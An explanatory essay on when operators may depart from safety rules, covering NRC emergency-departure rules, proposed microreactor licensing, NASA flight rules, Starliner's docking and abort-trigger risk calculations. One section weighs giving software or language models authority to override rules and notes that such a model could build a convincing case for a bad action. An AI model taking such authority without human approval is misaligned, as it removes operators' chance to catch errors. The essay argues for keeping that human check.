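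The licensee must notify the NRC within an hour of departing from a technical specification under this rule, and must send a written report within 60 days. It does not need the NRC's permission first. One organisation that commented on the rule in 1988 warned that seeking permission could divert staff at a critical moment.

*Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft NRC notice to plants, explains that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. Some people in the industry had doubted this because a widely used template for security plans had the emergency director obtain a senior operator's approval. The NRC replied that the template was one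 acceptable approach and that each company could choose whether to require both people's approval.

The rule makes it clear who is responsible by giving the final decision to the highest person in the chain of command, but that person may know less about the reactor than the operator at the controls. Requiring both to agree would take longer but would be safer when there is time.

When there is no emergency, a company that wants to delay a required shutdown has to ask the NRC, whose staff can agree not to enforce a technical specification for a limited period. In July 2014 the water in the cooling canals at Turkey Point, a Florida plant, was close to 100 °F, the limit above which the reactors had to shut down. The NRC temporarily let them run with warmer water, and in August it amended the licences to raise the limit to 104 °F. The NRC had time to decide because the water was warming over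 days.

### Where the rule came from

The NRC proposed the rule in 1982 and published the final version on April 1, 1983. According to Taylor, the agency had two older rules in mind. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea allow a ship to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger. American aviation rules let a pilot in command deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires, but the pilot must send a written report if the authorities ask for one.

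The emergency rule for reactors is narrower than the one for aircraft pilots. A control-room operator may depart from the rules only to protect people, when no permitted action appears good enough, and with the agreement of a senior operator, who is normally close at hand. A pilot may also act to save the aircraft, and doesn't have to consider permitted actions first or get anyone's approval.

Taylor's main example of why reactors need such a rule comes from Three Mile Island. The plant used nitrogen to push water out of its emergency tanks when pressure in the cooling system fell. Once a tank empties, the nitrogen can enter the cooling system, collect in the pipes and steam generators, and obstruct cooling. During the accident, operators needed to isolate the tanks while the reactor was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications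 prohibited isolating the tanks under those conditions.

Other reasons for a departure are more mundane. A routine test may fall due during an emergency, when it would distract the crew or take needed equipment out of service. Two emergency procedures may conflict if several pieces of equipment fail at once.

### The petition to repeal it

On April 18, 1988, Charles Young of Glen Ellyn, Illinois, asked the NRC to repeal both paragraphs. Young had worked for Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, and had earlier experience in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1987 he had complained to the state's utility regulator that Commonwealth Edison let operators turn off emergency water before the safety system had finished its job. The regulator dismissed the complaint because nuclear safety is a federal matter.

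Young argued that the technical specifications already contained the right response. They set the points at which safety systems start and require those systems to run for as long as the fuel is in danger. Young cited three investigations of Three Mile Island, including the Kemeny Commission's, as evidence that the core would have survived if operators had not interfered with the emergency injection. Young therefore argued that a rule allowing senior operators to depart from the specifications would make the same mistake more likely.

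The NRC received seven responses on behalf of eleven organisations, all opposed to the petition. They were not a neutral sample, since one came from a law firm representing five utilities. That firm pointed out that the accident happened before the rule existed and had several causes. It also said that following the specifications strictly in an emergency can be dangerous, because they cover a limited range of circumstances.

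Other commenters noted that the NRC already approved emergency procedures containing departures from the specifications. Operators might block an automatic action that would make things worse, defeat an interlock to open a better path for water, or connect equipment that was not built for safety. Inhibiting automatic depressurisation after a failed trip is the same kind of departure. In December 1990 Taylor recommended refusing the petition because it contained no new information showing that operators could do without this flexibility, and the rule is still in force.

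Young was right about the pumps at Three Mile Island. But the rule, had it existed, would not have justified cutting the flow, because the operators were permitted to leave the pumps on, and doing so would have protected the public. They misunderstood the state of the reactor, and operators who make that mistake can wrongly believe that all five conditions are met. The example of the nitrogen accumulator tanks is a good answer to Young's claim that safety never requires a departure from the rules, but it doesn't show that operators will usually recognise when one is needed.

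### Reactors that need no operator

A small reactor in a remote place may not have a senior operator on site, or perhaps any staff. On May 1, 2026, the NRC published a proposed rule for such plants, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, known as Part 57. It would divide plants into two classes by whether they need operators to act to keep radiation doses within a limit. The NRC would license each operator at an "operator-dependent" plant individually, much as it does now.

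At an "operator-independent" plant, a "generally licensed reactor operator" could run the controls. The NRC would license these operators as a class, so they would not apply for or receive individual licences. The company would train them, examine them using methods the NRC had approved, and report their names once a year. They would not need the medical check required at operator-dependent plants, but they would have to be able to shut the reactor down by hand immediately.

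The proposal would still let operators at these plants authorise an emergency departure from the licence, although the NRC does not expect them to perform any safety function or to have much influence on radiation doses. The NRC would give them this authority because it cannot predict every scenario, and because the emergency rule exists for situations that are "unanticipated and, therefore, unforeseeable". A design analysis showing that nobody has to act covers only the events that the analysts considered.

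This reasoning is sound, but operators may be out of practice when they need to act. The NRC acknowledges that very long periods may pass before anyone at some of these plants has to move the reactivity controls by hand. An operator might have to make the most difficult decision in the licence after years of mostly watching a screen. The company would need a programme to keep operators proficient, though it wouldn't have to provide a full-scale simulator. Since nobody can rehearse an unforeseen event, the programme would have to teach the general skill of working out what a reactor is doing when its instruments disagree.

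The same proposal would allow more automation in foreseeable situations. Existing rules don't allow a reactor to follow load, which means changing its output automatically in response to outside signals. Part 57 would allow this if automatic controls, automatic protection or a qualified person prevented demand for power from causing unsafe operation. Software could therefore raise and lower power without human approval, but only a person could authorise a departure from the licence.

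Part 53, another new set of licensing rules, is already final. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, says it was published on March 30, 2026, with an effective date of April 29. Part 53 can cover large, complex reactors as well as small ones, while Part 57 covers only simpler reactors and is meant to license them faster and in greater numbers. Part 53 introduced generally licensed operators, which Part 57 also uses, but under Part 53, plants that depend on people to limit an accident still need individually licensed operators.

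A presidential order required the NRC to issue the final Part 57 by November 23, 2026. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials expected to finish the rules required by the order on time. But by September 1, the NRC had rescheduled Part 57 for January 26, 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in early December.

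### Running a reactor from somewhere else

NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary of the rule, lists remote and autonomous operation among the features applicants could include. Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026) reported that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, described the proposal as designed for "safety, scale, and speed". The intended uses include remote communities, military bases and disaster relief, where a large operating staff would be hard to house.

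Cost is a strong part of the case. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, who would cost $750,000 a year at an illustrative $150,000 each. A reactor that produces 1 megawatt of electricity and runs 90% of the time makes about 7,900 megawatt-hours a year, so that post adds about $95 per megawatt-hour. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, it adds about 10 cents. If one person could watch 20 such small reactors from a central office, the cost would fall to about $5 per megawatt-hour.

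The same arrangement makes emergency approval less reliable. Suppose the radio link is down 1% of the time. If emergencies and link failures were independent, the remote operator would be out of reach in one emergency in 100. But a storm can damage a reactor's surroundings and its link together. If storms caused a tenth of emergencies and cut the link in half of those, the chance of being unable to reach the operator would be

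$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059$$

or about 6%. A second link by a different route, such as a satellite, would help if the same storm couldn't disable both.

Identical reactors can also need help at the same time. Suppose three of the 20 have a fault that leaves 10 minutes before harm becomes unavoidable. If detection and diagnosis take a minute and the action takes two, seven minutes remain for approval. An operator who spends four minutes on each request would decide the first in time, but the second only after eight minutes and the third after twelve. A company could staff the office to handle simultaneous faults, but that would reduce the savings.

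An operator-independent reactor must be designed to keep people safe without any action, so a missed approval should usually have little effect. It is a problem only in events that the design analysis left out. Those events are rare, but they are the reason for keeping a person with the authority to approve a departure from the rules.

### Flight rules and who may set them aside

NASA's flight rules are the spaceflight counterpart of a reactor's technical specifications, but they are internal instructions rather than licence conditions. Engineers, flight controllers and astronauts agree on them before a mission. The rules specify, for example, how many thrusters a spacecraft needs to approach the space station. NASA usually records the reason for a rule beside it, so a flight director can tell whether that reason still applies.

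The flight director has authority to depart from the rules when the situation requires it. During Challenger's abort to orbit in 1985, for example, the decision to inhibit the engine limits went through the flight director before it reached the crew.

Under federal regulations, Shuttle commanders had "absolute authority" to do whatever they judged necessary for the safety of the people aboard. The commander of the International Space Station normally takes direction from the flight director but may act alone to deal with urgent threats to the crew or the station. This authority matters most when the crew has no contact with the ground. A commander at Mars would have to use it far more often because of the signal delay.

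A person authorised to depart from the rules can do so only if the controls allow it. NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft, NASA-STD-8719.29, therefore requires that the crew be able to override higher-level software and automation manually, as long as the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event" (requirement 4.4.2). The standard's examples of such automation include automatic aborts and automatic changes of configuration or operating mode.

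The exception allows designers to leave the automation in charge if a rocket would break up while a pilot was taking control. It does not apply merely because the crew might later make a poor decision. The requirement ensures that the crew can take control, but when they should do so remains a matter for flight rules and judgement.

The Apollo 14 team had to improvise an override of this kind in February 1971. A few hours before the landing, a faulty switch in the lunar module began sending false abort signals, probably because of a loose piece of metal. A false signal during the descent would have made the computer abandon the landing. Don Eyles, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out a series of keystrokes that made the computer behave as if an abort were already under way, so it would ignore the switch. Mission control approved the procedure and radioed it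 to the crew, and Edgar Mitchell typed it in.

The landing succeeded. Eyles knew the software well enough to block one false signal and still leave the crew a way to start a real abort, although the abort button would no longer have worked normally. He also had a few hours to work in, which a launch would not have allowed.

### Starliner's docking

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on June 5, 2024, on its first flight with a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the space station the next day, its software switched off five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module because they were producing too little thrust.

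Wilmore told the news site Ars Technica about the approach in 2025. After four thrusters failed, Starliner could no longer fully control its movement along three axes and its rotation about them. Wilmore was flying by hand and could not move the capsule forward. The flight rules reportedly required Starliner to break off the approach after losing that many thrusters, but mission control waived the rule.

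Retreating was not obviously safer, because Starliner needed working thrusters to hold the right orientation when it left orbit, and Wilmore doubted that it could get home. Flight controllers had him release the controls so that they could reset the failed thrusters. By Wilmore's account, two started working again before the fifth failed. Controllers eventually recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked automatically.

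The software had taken weak thrusters out of use, as its designers intended. Controllers reversed this without knowing why the thrusters were weak. They also let the capsule stay nearby when the rule called for it to leave, which exposed the seven people already on the station to some risk of a collision.

The case would probably have met conditions like those of the reactor rule, with protecting the crew substituted for protecting the public. There was an emergency, and the crew could have lost control if they had waited. One permitted action, retreat, was apparent, but it might not have protected them adequately. The flight rule had been written to protect the station and a capsule that could still fly home, so part of its purpose no longer applied once the capsule's ability to return was in doubt.

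Later ground tests suggested that heat had made a Teflon seal inside the thrusters swell and restrict propellant flow, which would explain why the thrusters recovered after a pause in firing. The controllers didn't know this at the time, so their success partly depended on luck. NASA sent Starliner home empty in September, and it landed safely. In February 2026 the agency published its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because the spacecraft had lost manoeuvrability near the station. The investigators blamed inadequate testing and poor management as well as the hardware.

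A controller that followed the flight rule exactly would have backed away. One that only compared the risks of docking and retreating might have chosen to dock, but it would have needed to estimate whether the thrusters would recover, and nobody had the data for that. Either way, a person had to act on a guess. The episode is evidence that experienced people can make such guesses well, though a single success can't show how often they do.

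### Whether a machine could meet the conditions

As written, 50.54(y) excludes a machine from giving the approval, which must come from a licensed senior operator or someone above that person in the company. Software could still recommend the action, assemble the evidence for it and carry it out, because paragraph (x) gives permission to the licensee without specifying who or what must perform the action. The legal barrier is therefore the requirement that a person approve the action, which the NRC could change by amending paragraph (y). The Atomic Energy Act separately requires the NRC to license individuals who manipulate a reactor's controls.

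Software could probably judge some of the conditions better than a person. It can continuously estimate the time to criticality, so it could tell whether an action is needed immediately. It can also check hundreds of permitted alternatives in the time an operator takes to find the right page. Missing a permitted action would therefore be harder to justify, and software might depart from the licence less often.

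Supporters of machine authority can also point to emergencies in which no qualified person is available. If the radio link to an unstaffed reactor fails, a rule requiring human approval prevents any departure from procedure. That may be right for a reactor that stays safe without help, but it could be fatal on a spacecraft whose crew is unconscious.

The objection to letting software use the emergency rule is that the rule applies to situations nobody foresaw. If engineers can describe a situation well enough to program and test the response, they can ask the NRC to approve it in advance, and the software needs no emergency authority. Otherwise, they can't have tested how the software will behave. Having the software check hundreds of alternatives doesn't help if the model behind all of them is wrong. At Three Mile Island, a controller whose model assumed that a full pressurizer always meant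 a full reactor would have reached the operators' mistaken conclusion faster.

People are untested in unforeseen situations too, but they can draw on knowledge from outside the plant's models, question an instrument's reading, or telephone someone who built the equipment. Language models also have broad knowledge, which makes them more plausible candidates for this task than older controllers. But this knowledge also gives them more ways to construct a convincing case for a bad action. The assistant tested on the HTR-PM600 simulator needed approval for anything important, so the test does not show how such a model would use its own authority.

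The task is even harder because justified departures are rare. Suppose that one serious alarm in 10,000 calls for a departure, and that a controller wrongly finds one justified in 1% of the other alarms. Even if it never misses a real case, it will make about 100 unjustified departures for each justified one. For half of its departures to be justified, it would need to be wrong in no more than about one in 10,000 of the other alarms. Human operators have the same problem, and requiring a second person's approval is one way to reduce their errors. A second copy of the same software would add little, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

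Another reason to require human approval is that a person can be held responsible. The NRC can question a senior operator after the event, and under Part 57 it could bar a generally licensed operator from working. It could order a company to remove faulty software, but only after the software had acted, possibly at every reactor that used it. But the company is already responsible for its actions under paragraph (x), so the NRC could still punish the company if a machine made the decision. The stronger argument for human approval is that it gives someone a chance to notice an error before the action is taken.

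A controller often doesn't need authority to depart from the rules. The licence normally allows a reactor to be tripped early, so software can do this without breaking a rule. Software would need that authority to delay a required stop or block a protective action. A workable division would let software stop most reactors on its own but require a person to approve any decision to keep a reactor running that the rules didn't foresee.

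The software would need a default for when nobody answers. It could show the operator the proposed departure, the permitted alternatives it had rejected and the time remaining. If the operator had not approved the departure by the last moment a permitted action could still work, the software would take that action. For a stationary reactor, the default would usually be a trip. For a capsule in Starliner's position, the permitted action might kill the crew, so mission planners would have to choose the default for each phase of flight before launch.

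## Weighing a false stop against a missed one, and crew against public

When planners set a default, the better choice depends on how much harm a false stop and a missed stop would each do, and on how likely the alarm is to be true.

### The threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a stop signal is true. Let $F$ be the loss from an unnecessary stop, and $M$ the extra expected loss from holding off a necessary one. $M$ counts only the extra loss because a real fault may do some harm even after a prompt stop. Stopping adds an expected loss of $(1-p)F$ and holding off adds $pM$, so holding off is better when

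$$pM < (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Both losses can be measured as the chance that a rocket's crew dies. Suppose that aborting from a healthy rocket kills the crew one time in 50, so $F = 0.02$, and that staying on a failing rocket raises the chance of death by 50 percentage points, so $M = 0.5$. The threshold is then 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. The crew should leave unless the alarm is at least 96% likely to be false.

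For a reactor the threshold is usually much lower. If an unnecessary trip led to core damage one time in a million, and ignoring a true signal led to it one time in 100, the threshold would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the alarm is true, so the reactor should trip even if the alarm is 99.9% likely to be false. Counting the lost electricity would raise the threshold somewhat.

The threshold can also change during a flight, as it did during Challenger's abort to orbit in 1985. If an unnecessary second engine shutdown would at first have had a 30% chance of killing the crew, $F$ would have been 0.3 and the threshold almost 38%. $F$ fell sharply once the Shuttle could reach Europe on one engine, which supports the decision to turn the automatic shutdown limits back on at that point.

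### When the probability is uncertain

Engineers rarely know $p$ exactly. For a single choice between stopping and continuing, only its average matters, because the expected losses change linearly with $p$. Suppose there is an 80% chance that $p$ is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The more likely value is below the 4% threshold, but the average is 4.8%, so the controller should stop.

It could do better by first finding out which value is right. Stopping at once adds an expected loss of 0.019. If the controller checks first, then holds off at 1% and stops at 20%, the expected loss is

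$$0.8(0.01)(0.5) + 0.2(0.8)(0.02) = 0.0072$$

The check is therefore worth making if the delay lowers the crew's chance of surviving a real failure by less than about 30 percentage points. During a launch, a half-second delay might lower it by more than that.

Sensors that share a fault cause a different problem, because their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. Let $q$ be the chance of a real fault and $a$ the chance that every sensor reports one falsely. If the sensors always detect a real fault, then

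$$p = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)a}$$

In the table, $q$ is set at 1 in 100,000 and each sensor's chance of a false reading at 1%. In the last column, 5% of those false readings affect every sensor at once.

| Sensors reporting a fault | Chance it is real if false readings are independent | Chance it is real if 5% are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two | 9% | 1.7% |
| Three | 91% | 2.0% |

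With a 4% threshold, two sensors would justify an abort if they were independent, but not if they shared faults. If they did share faults, adding a third sensor of the same type would barely help, and a different kind would be more useful.

### How NASA chose its abort triggers

An abort trigger is a measurement and a limit that together show when a rocket's crew is in danger. In *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection*, Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson describe how NASA compared possible triggers for SLS. Each trigger's value was the increase in the crew's chance of survival, minus the losses from false aborts.

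The team started with a list of failures that could end the mission in each phase of flight, and took the probability of each from NASA's risk models. For each failure, they worked out which trigger would detect it first, which would back it up, how often each would miss it, and how much warning the crew would get. Other engineers modelled the pressure wave, fireball and debris from an explosion to estimate whether the Orion capsule could escape in that time.

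For a trigger that detects a failure first, the gain in crew survival is

$$B = P \times s \times (1-m) \times e$$

where $P$ is the probability of the failure on one mission, $s$ is the share of cases assigned to that trigger, $m$ is the chance that it misses the failure, and $e$ is the chance that the crew survives the abort. A backup trigger gets credit only for cases that the first triggers missed.

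NASA does not publish the real SLS figures. Lo and colleagues instead give a fictitious example of a failure that happens once in 100,000 missions:

| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Backup trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | All that the others miss |
| Chance of missing the failure | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Warning compared with trigger 1 | Same | 500 milliseconds less | 800 milliseconds less |
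| Chance that the crew survives the abort | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Crews saved per billion missions | 6,840 | 760 | 50 |

Together the triggers save the crew in about 76.5% of these failures. In this example, earlier warning would save more crews than better detection. If trigger 1 never missed a failure, it would save about 320 more crews per billion missions, beyond those the backup already saves. If trigger 2 gave as much warning as trigger 1, with the same 90% survival, it would save 950 more.

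False aborts have to come off this gain. If a trigger causes a false abort with probability $a$ per mission, and the crew survives such an abort with probability $e_0$, the net gain in crew survival is

$$B_{\text{net}} = B - a(1-e_0)$$

Each false abort also loses the mission. To account for this, Lo and colleagues describe adding triggers one at a time. Engineers would choose the trigger with the largest extra gain, recalculate the gains of the remaining triggers, and repeat. They would stop when the next trigger's extra gain fell to about the extra probability of losing the mission to a false abort.

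NASA did not use this procedure for SLS because it would have taken too much time and staff. Instead, the team evaluated whole sets of triggers and credited each saved crew to the trigger that would have acted first. This method works well for the set as a whole, but it can overstate a trigger's value if another would have caught the same failures slightly later.

The one-at-a-time procedure also contains a value judgement that losing a mission is about as bad as losing a crew. It stops adding triggers when the next one would cause about one lost mission for every crew it saved. If a false abort killed the crew only one time in 50, crew survival alone would justify up to 50 false aborts for each crew saved.

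Lo and colleagues write that NASA worries so much about false aborts because an SLS flight could cost up to a billion dollars, and wasting one might endanger the whole programme. They also say astronauts have historically accepted high risks, so NASA did not set the triggers to favour crew safety if that meant many false aborts. They say the right balance is still debated.

### How extra sensors change the trade

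*Knowing When to Stop* (Fussell and Rahaman, 2018) compares several sensor arrangements using made-up but realistic failure rates. In the paper's example, a sensor that fails low can hide a real danger, and one that fails high can cause a false abort.

The first three columns of figures in the table below are theirs. The last column is an illustrative calculation, again with $F = 0.02$ and $M = 0.5$. It assumes that one flight in 50 needs the abort and leaves out software failures.

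| Arrangement | Unable to detect a danger | False abort | Either one, including software failures | Crews lost per billion flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 113 |
| Two sensors, either can abort | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 | 66 |
| Independent sensor added | Less than 1 in a billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 190,000 | 80 |
| Three-out-of-four voting | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 310,000 | 14 |

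A second sensor makes a missed abort much less likely but doubles the chance of a false one. Three-out-of-four voting makes both errors less likely, for the same reason that voting helps in reactors, but it needs more hardware. Adding an independent sensor to the two-sensor design nearly eliminates missed aborts but causes enough false ones to make the design worse overall.

Fussell and Rahaman's combined figure counts both kinds of failure equally, although a false abort is always risky and a sensor that can't detect danger harms the crew only if a danger arises. The ranking is the same in the last column, but it might differ for a less reliable rocket or a safer escape system.

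### Limits on the total risk

Several limits on the total risk to crews and the public constrain how designers set $F$ and $M$. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports a threshold of 1 in 30 for losing the crew on each of the first two Artemis Moon landings, from launch to splashdown, including 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon. The inspector general finished the report before NASA reorganised the programme in February 2026. NASA set a stricter requirement of 1 in 270 for commercial flights to the International Space Station.

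The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits public risk from commercial launches under 14 CFR Part 450. The NRC's 1986 safety goals cover nuclear power plants. Its proposed Part 57 would add a limit on the radiation dose after an accident at a small reactor. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) describes this limit, in section 57.25(a), as a condition a design must meet to use the new rules.

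| Measure | Value | People it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, early Artemis landings | 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew per mission | Crew |
| NASA, commercial station flights | 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew per mission | Crew |
| FAA, collective risk | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | The public as a whole |
| FAA, individual risk | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty per launch | Each member of the public |
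| NRC, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Plant neighbours, indirectly |
| NRC, large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | Plant neighbours |
| NRC, large release from new designs | 1 in a million per reactor per year | Plant neighbours |
| Proposed section 57.25(a) | 1 rem (10 millisieverts) during an accident | Anyone in the area outside the plant's control |

The Artemis thresholds allow a risk of about 1 in 120 of losing the crew during everything except operations at the Moon. False aborts would account for very little of that risk. Hanson, Hill and Beard, in *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, describe a target of one false abort in a million flights for Ares I, a crewed rocket that NASA cancelled in 2010. If one in 50 of those aborts killed the crew, the risk would be 1 in 50 million per flight, so such a strict target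 mainly protects the mission.

The FAA's rules define a casualty as a death or serious injury. If 200 launches a year each carried the maximum collective risk allowed, they would cause about one public casualty every 50 years. The FAA allows somewhat more risk for workers at neighbouring launch sites. An executive order in August 2025 told the government to reconsider Part 450, which sets these limits, so they may change.

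The average risk can be acceptable even when a particular failure would be disastrous, so Part 450 also covers the consequences of individual failures. If a foreseeable failure could cause more than 0.001 expected casualties outside controlled areas, the operator must be able to abort the flight or show that the rocket is reliable enough. If it could cause more than 0.01, the flight safety system must meet the strictest reliability standard. The flight abort rules must also require ending a flight before it enters an area of greater public exposure if the rocket can no longer complete a useful mission.

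The NRC sets two health goals for people living near a nuclear plant. For an average person within a mile, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. Within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from other causes. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC uses the frequencies of core damage and large radioactive releases as substitutes. A plant that exceeds a goal does not automatically lose its licence.

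If each of the about 94 American reactors just met the goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be about one core-damage accident a century among them. One unnecessary trip a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, would contribute 1% of a reactor's goal. Extra trips therefore usually add little risk, unless the plant has many of them or its cooling equipment is in poor condition.

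The proposed 1 rem limit is different because it does not depend on the accident's probability. One rem is about the dose a person in the United States receives from natural background radiation in three years. Dickson and colleagues say applicants would have to meet the limit for the most severe accident they considered credible, or for a hypothetical worst case. The designers of a controller for such a reactor could not justify a larger dose by showing that the accident was unlikely.

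### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

At the 1 in 30 threshold, a crew of four faces an average of 0.13 deaths per mission. That is over 1,000 times the casualties the FAA allows among the entire public for one launch. The usual justification is that astronauts, unlike people on the ground, have agreed to the risk.

Astronauts' consent is relatively well informed. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the Artemis II crew joined the final risk review by video. They wanted to hear how managers had assessed the capsule's heat shield, because a similar shield had returned from the previous flight with cracks and missing material. Astronauts have also knowingly flown on spacecraft with little flight history. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* notes that crews flew on the first Shuttle launch and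 on the third Saturn V, after the second had engine problems.

An astronaut who agrees to fly has not necessarily agreed to every override. The astronaut might accept the danger of an explosion but object to extra danger from a trigger set to avoid wasting a rocket. NASA could show crews how often each trigger would miss a failure and how long flight termination would be delayed to let them escape. The astronauts could then agree to the rules before launch, since they would have no time to discuss them in an emergency.

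Private passengers are in a less secure position. American launch companies must tell them about the risks in writing, explain that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and get their signed consent. Congress has largely barred the FAA until January 2028 from regulating spacecraft design to protect passengers. They may also understand much less of the engineering than professional astronauts do.

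People under a launch path can't individually refuse the flight, and most will never know it put them at risk. Regulators accept that small risk on their behalf. People near a proposed reactor may be able to comment or take part in a hearing, but they can't individually veto it either. Some benefit from the electricity or jobs, while others get little in return.

In a remote town with one reactor, a missed stop could expose residents to radiation, and a false stop in winter could leave the same people without heat. Minimizing total losses is easier to justify there because the same community benefits. During a launch, minimizing total losses can shift risk from a crew that agreed to it to people who did not.

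### Whether the public always comes first

NASA's safety policy ranks the public first, followed by astronauts and pilots, then other workers, then valuable equipment. If the ranking were absolute, NASA could never launch a crew, because every launch adds a little public risk that cancelling it would remove.

The delay in flight termination is another exception, since NASA accepts some extra danger to people on the ground to give the crew time to escape.

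The ranking works better as two limits on risk. The limit for the public is much stricter than the one for the crew, and mission planners can't exceed it to save the crew or the rocket. Below the public limit, they can accept slightly more public risk if it makes the crew much safer. The NRC has similarly set separate radiation limits for decades, allowing nuclear workers up to 5 rem a year but members of the public only 0.1 rem a year from a licensed plant.

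### When a limit and a total disagree

A fixed limit rules out any option that puts a particular group at too much risk. Comparing totals means adding up everyone's expected losses under each option and choosing the option with the lowest total. In a hypothetical case, a rocket carrying four people has veered off course, and its controller can destroy it immediately or wait two seconds for the capsule to get clear.

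| | Destroy immediately | Wait two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crew deaths | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected public casualties | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.601 | 0.22 |
| Public casualties within a limit of 0.01? | Yes | No |

Waiting causes fewer casualties in total, saving an average of 1.4 crew members while adding 0.019 public casualties. A strict limit of 0.01 public casualties would require immediate destruction. A controller that added up losses would choose immediate destruction only if it counted each public casualty as about 74 crew deaths.

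The fixed limit has two advantages, although it looks harsh here. Software can check it quickly, and the protection for people on the ground does not depend on how many people are aboard. That protection should not weaken because a company sold more seats. If the rule instead added crew and public risk into one total, replacing the four astronauts with 40 passengers would justify ten times as much public risk for the same improvement in their chance of escape.

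The limit has two weaknesses. An option with 0.0099 expected public casualties is acceptable and one with 0.0101 is not, however many more crew members the second would save. The limit also gives no reason to reduce public risk further once an option is below it.

Planners can avoid many of these conflicts before launch by including the escape delay in the calculation and moving the destruct lines farther from towns, so the controller can wait two seconds and still meet the public limit. In the earlier flight-termination example, this would mean moving the lines by roughly 10 km, and more rockets would be lost unnecessarily. If planners can't find a route with enough room, they should change the rocket or the flight path, or not launch.

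A total can also be too lenient when nobody is aboard. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that would cause an average of 0.05 public casualties. The expected number is 0.00005 per launch, half the FAA's collective limit. But once the failure has happened, the expected number is 0.05, five times the level at which Part 450 calls for the most reliable kind of flight safety system. A controller responding to the failure should use the second figure, because the failure's low probability no longer matters.

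### Objections to the probabilities

Some NASA managers doubt that loss-of-crew estimates mean much. Before Artemis II, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality." Wattles reports that NASA had estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing the uncrewed Orion on Artemis I but gave no figure for Artemis II. According to Scientific American, Honeycutt said that about half of new rockets succeed but thought the chances for Artemis II were much better.

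SLS had flown only once, so its flight record could not settle the question. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of losing a crew is below 1 in 30, NASA would need 89 flights without a loss. Risk estimates can also differ widely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

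One reply is that engineers can use test results and experience with individual parts as well as complete flights, and SLS uses many parts from the Shuttle. Lo and colleagues also argue that their measure of crew survival is useful only for comparisons. If the estimated probability of an engine explosion is ten times too high, two triggers that detect the same explosion will both look ten times too valuable, but the better one will still rank first.

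This doesn't help much with deciding whether a trigger is worth its false aborts. An estimate that is ten times too high overstates how many crews the trigger would save but doesn't change the number of false aborts. NASA still has to decide, and any limit it chooses implies assumptions about how likely the failure is and how bad a false abort would be. Writing those numbers down at least lets others challenge them.

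Models can also underestimate how often extreme readings occur. The Ares I team simulated 2,000 flights in which nothing failed, then set trigger limits by assuming that the readings followed a bell curve. The limits should have caused only one false abort in a million flights. But when the team repeated the simulations with new random conditions, some healthy rockets aborted. One reading was so extreme that a bell curve would produce it only about once in a billion times.

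Hanson and colleagues therefore fitted a different curve to the most extreme 5% of readings. They also divided the false-abort target among different parts of the climb. If the rocket passed through 100 largely independent sections, each could contribute only one false abort in 100 million flights. Even then, a few readings exceeded the new limits, so the engineers added more margin by judgement. The simulations had exposed a bad assumption before anyone flew, but the final false-abort rate was partly a guess.

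With a higher limit, the system will usually still detect a rocket that is losing control, because the rocket keeps turning faster until it crosses the limit. But the system detects the failure later, which leaves the crew less time to escape. Adding margin against strange readings therefore makes it more likely that an abort will come too late.

Another objection is that a risk model includes only the failures somebody thought of. Engineers can respond by calculating how much missing risk would change the decision. If the threshold is 4% and the estimate is 1%, the omitted failures would have to add about three percentage points. If the estimate is 3.5%, half a point would be enough, so the controller should not treat holding off on a shutdown as clearly better.

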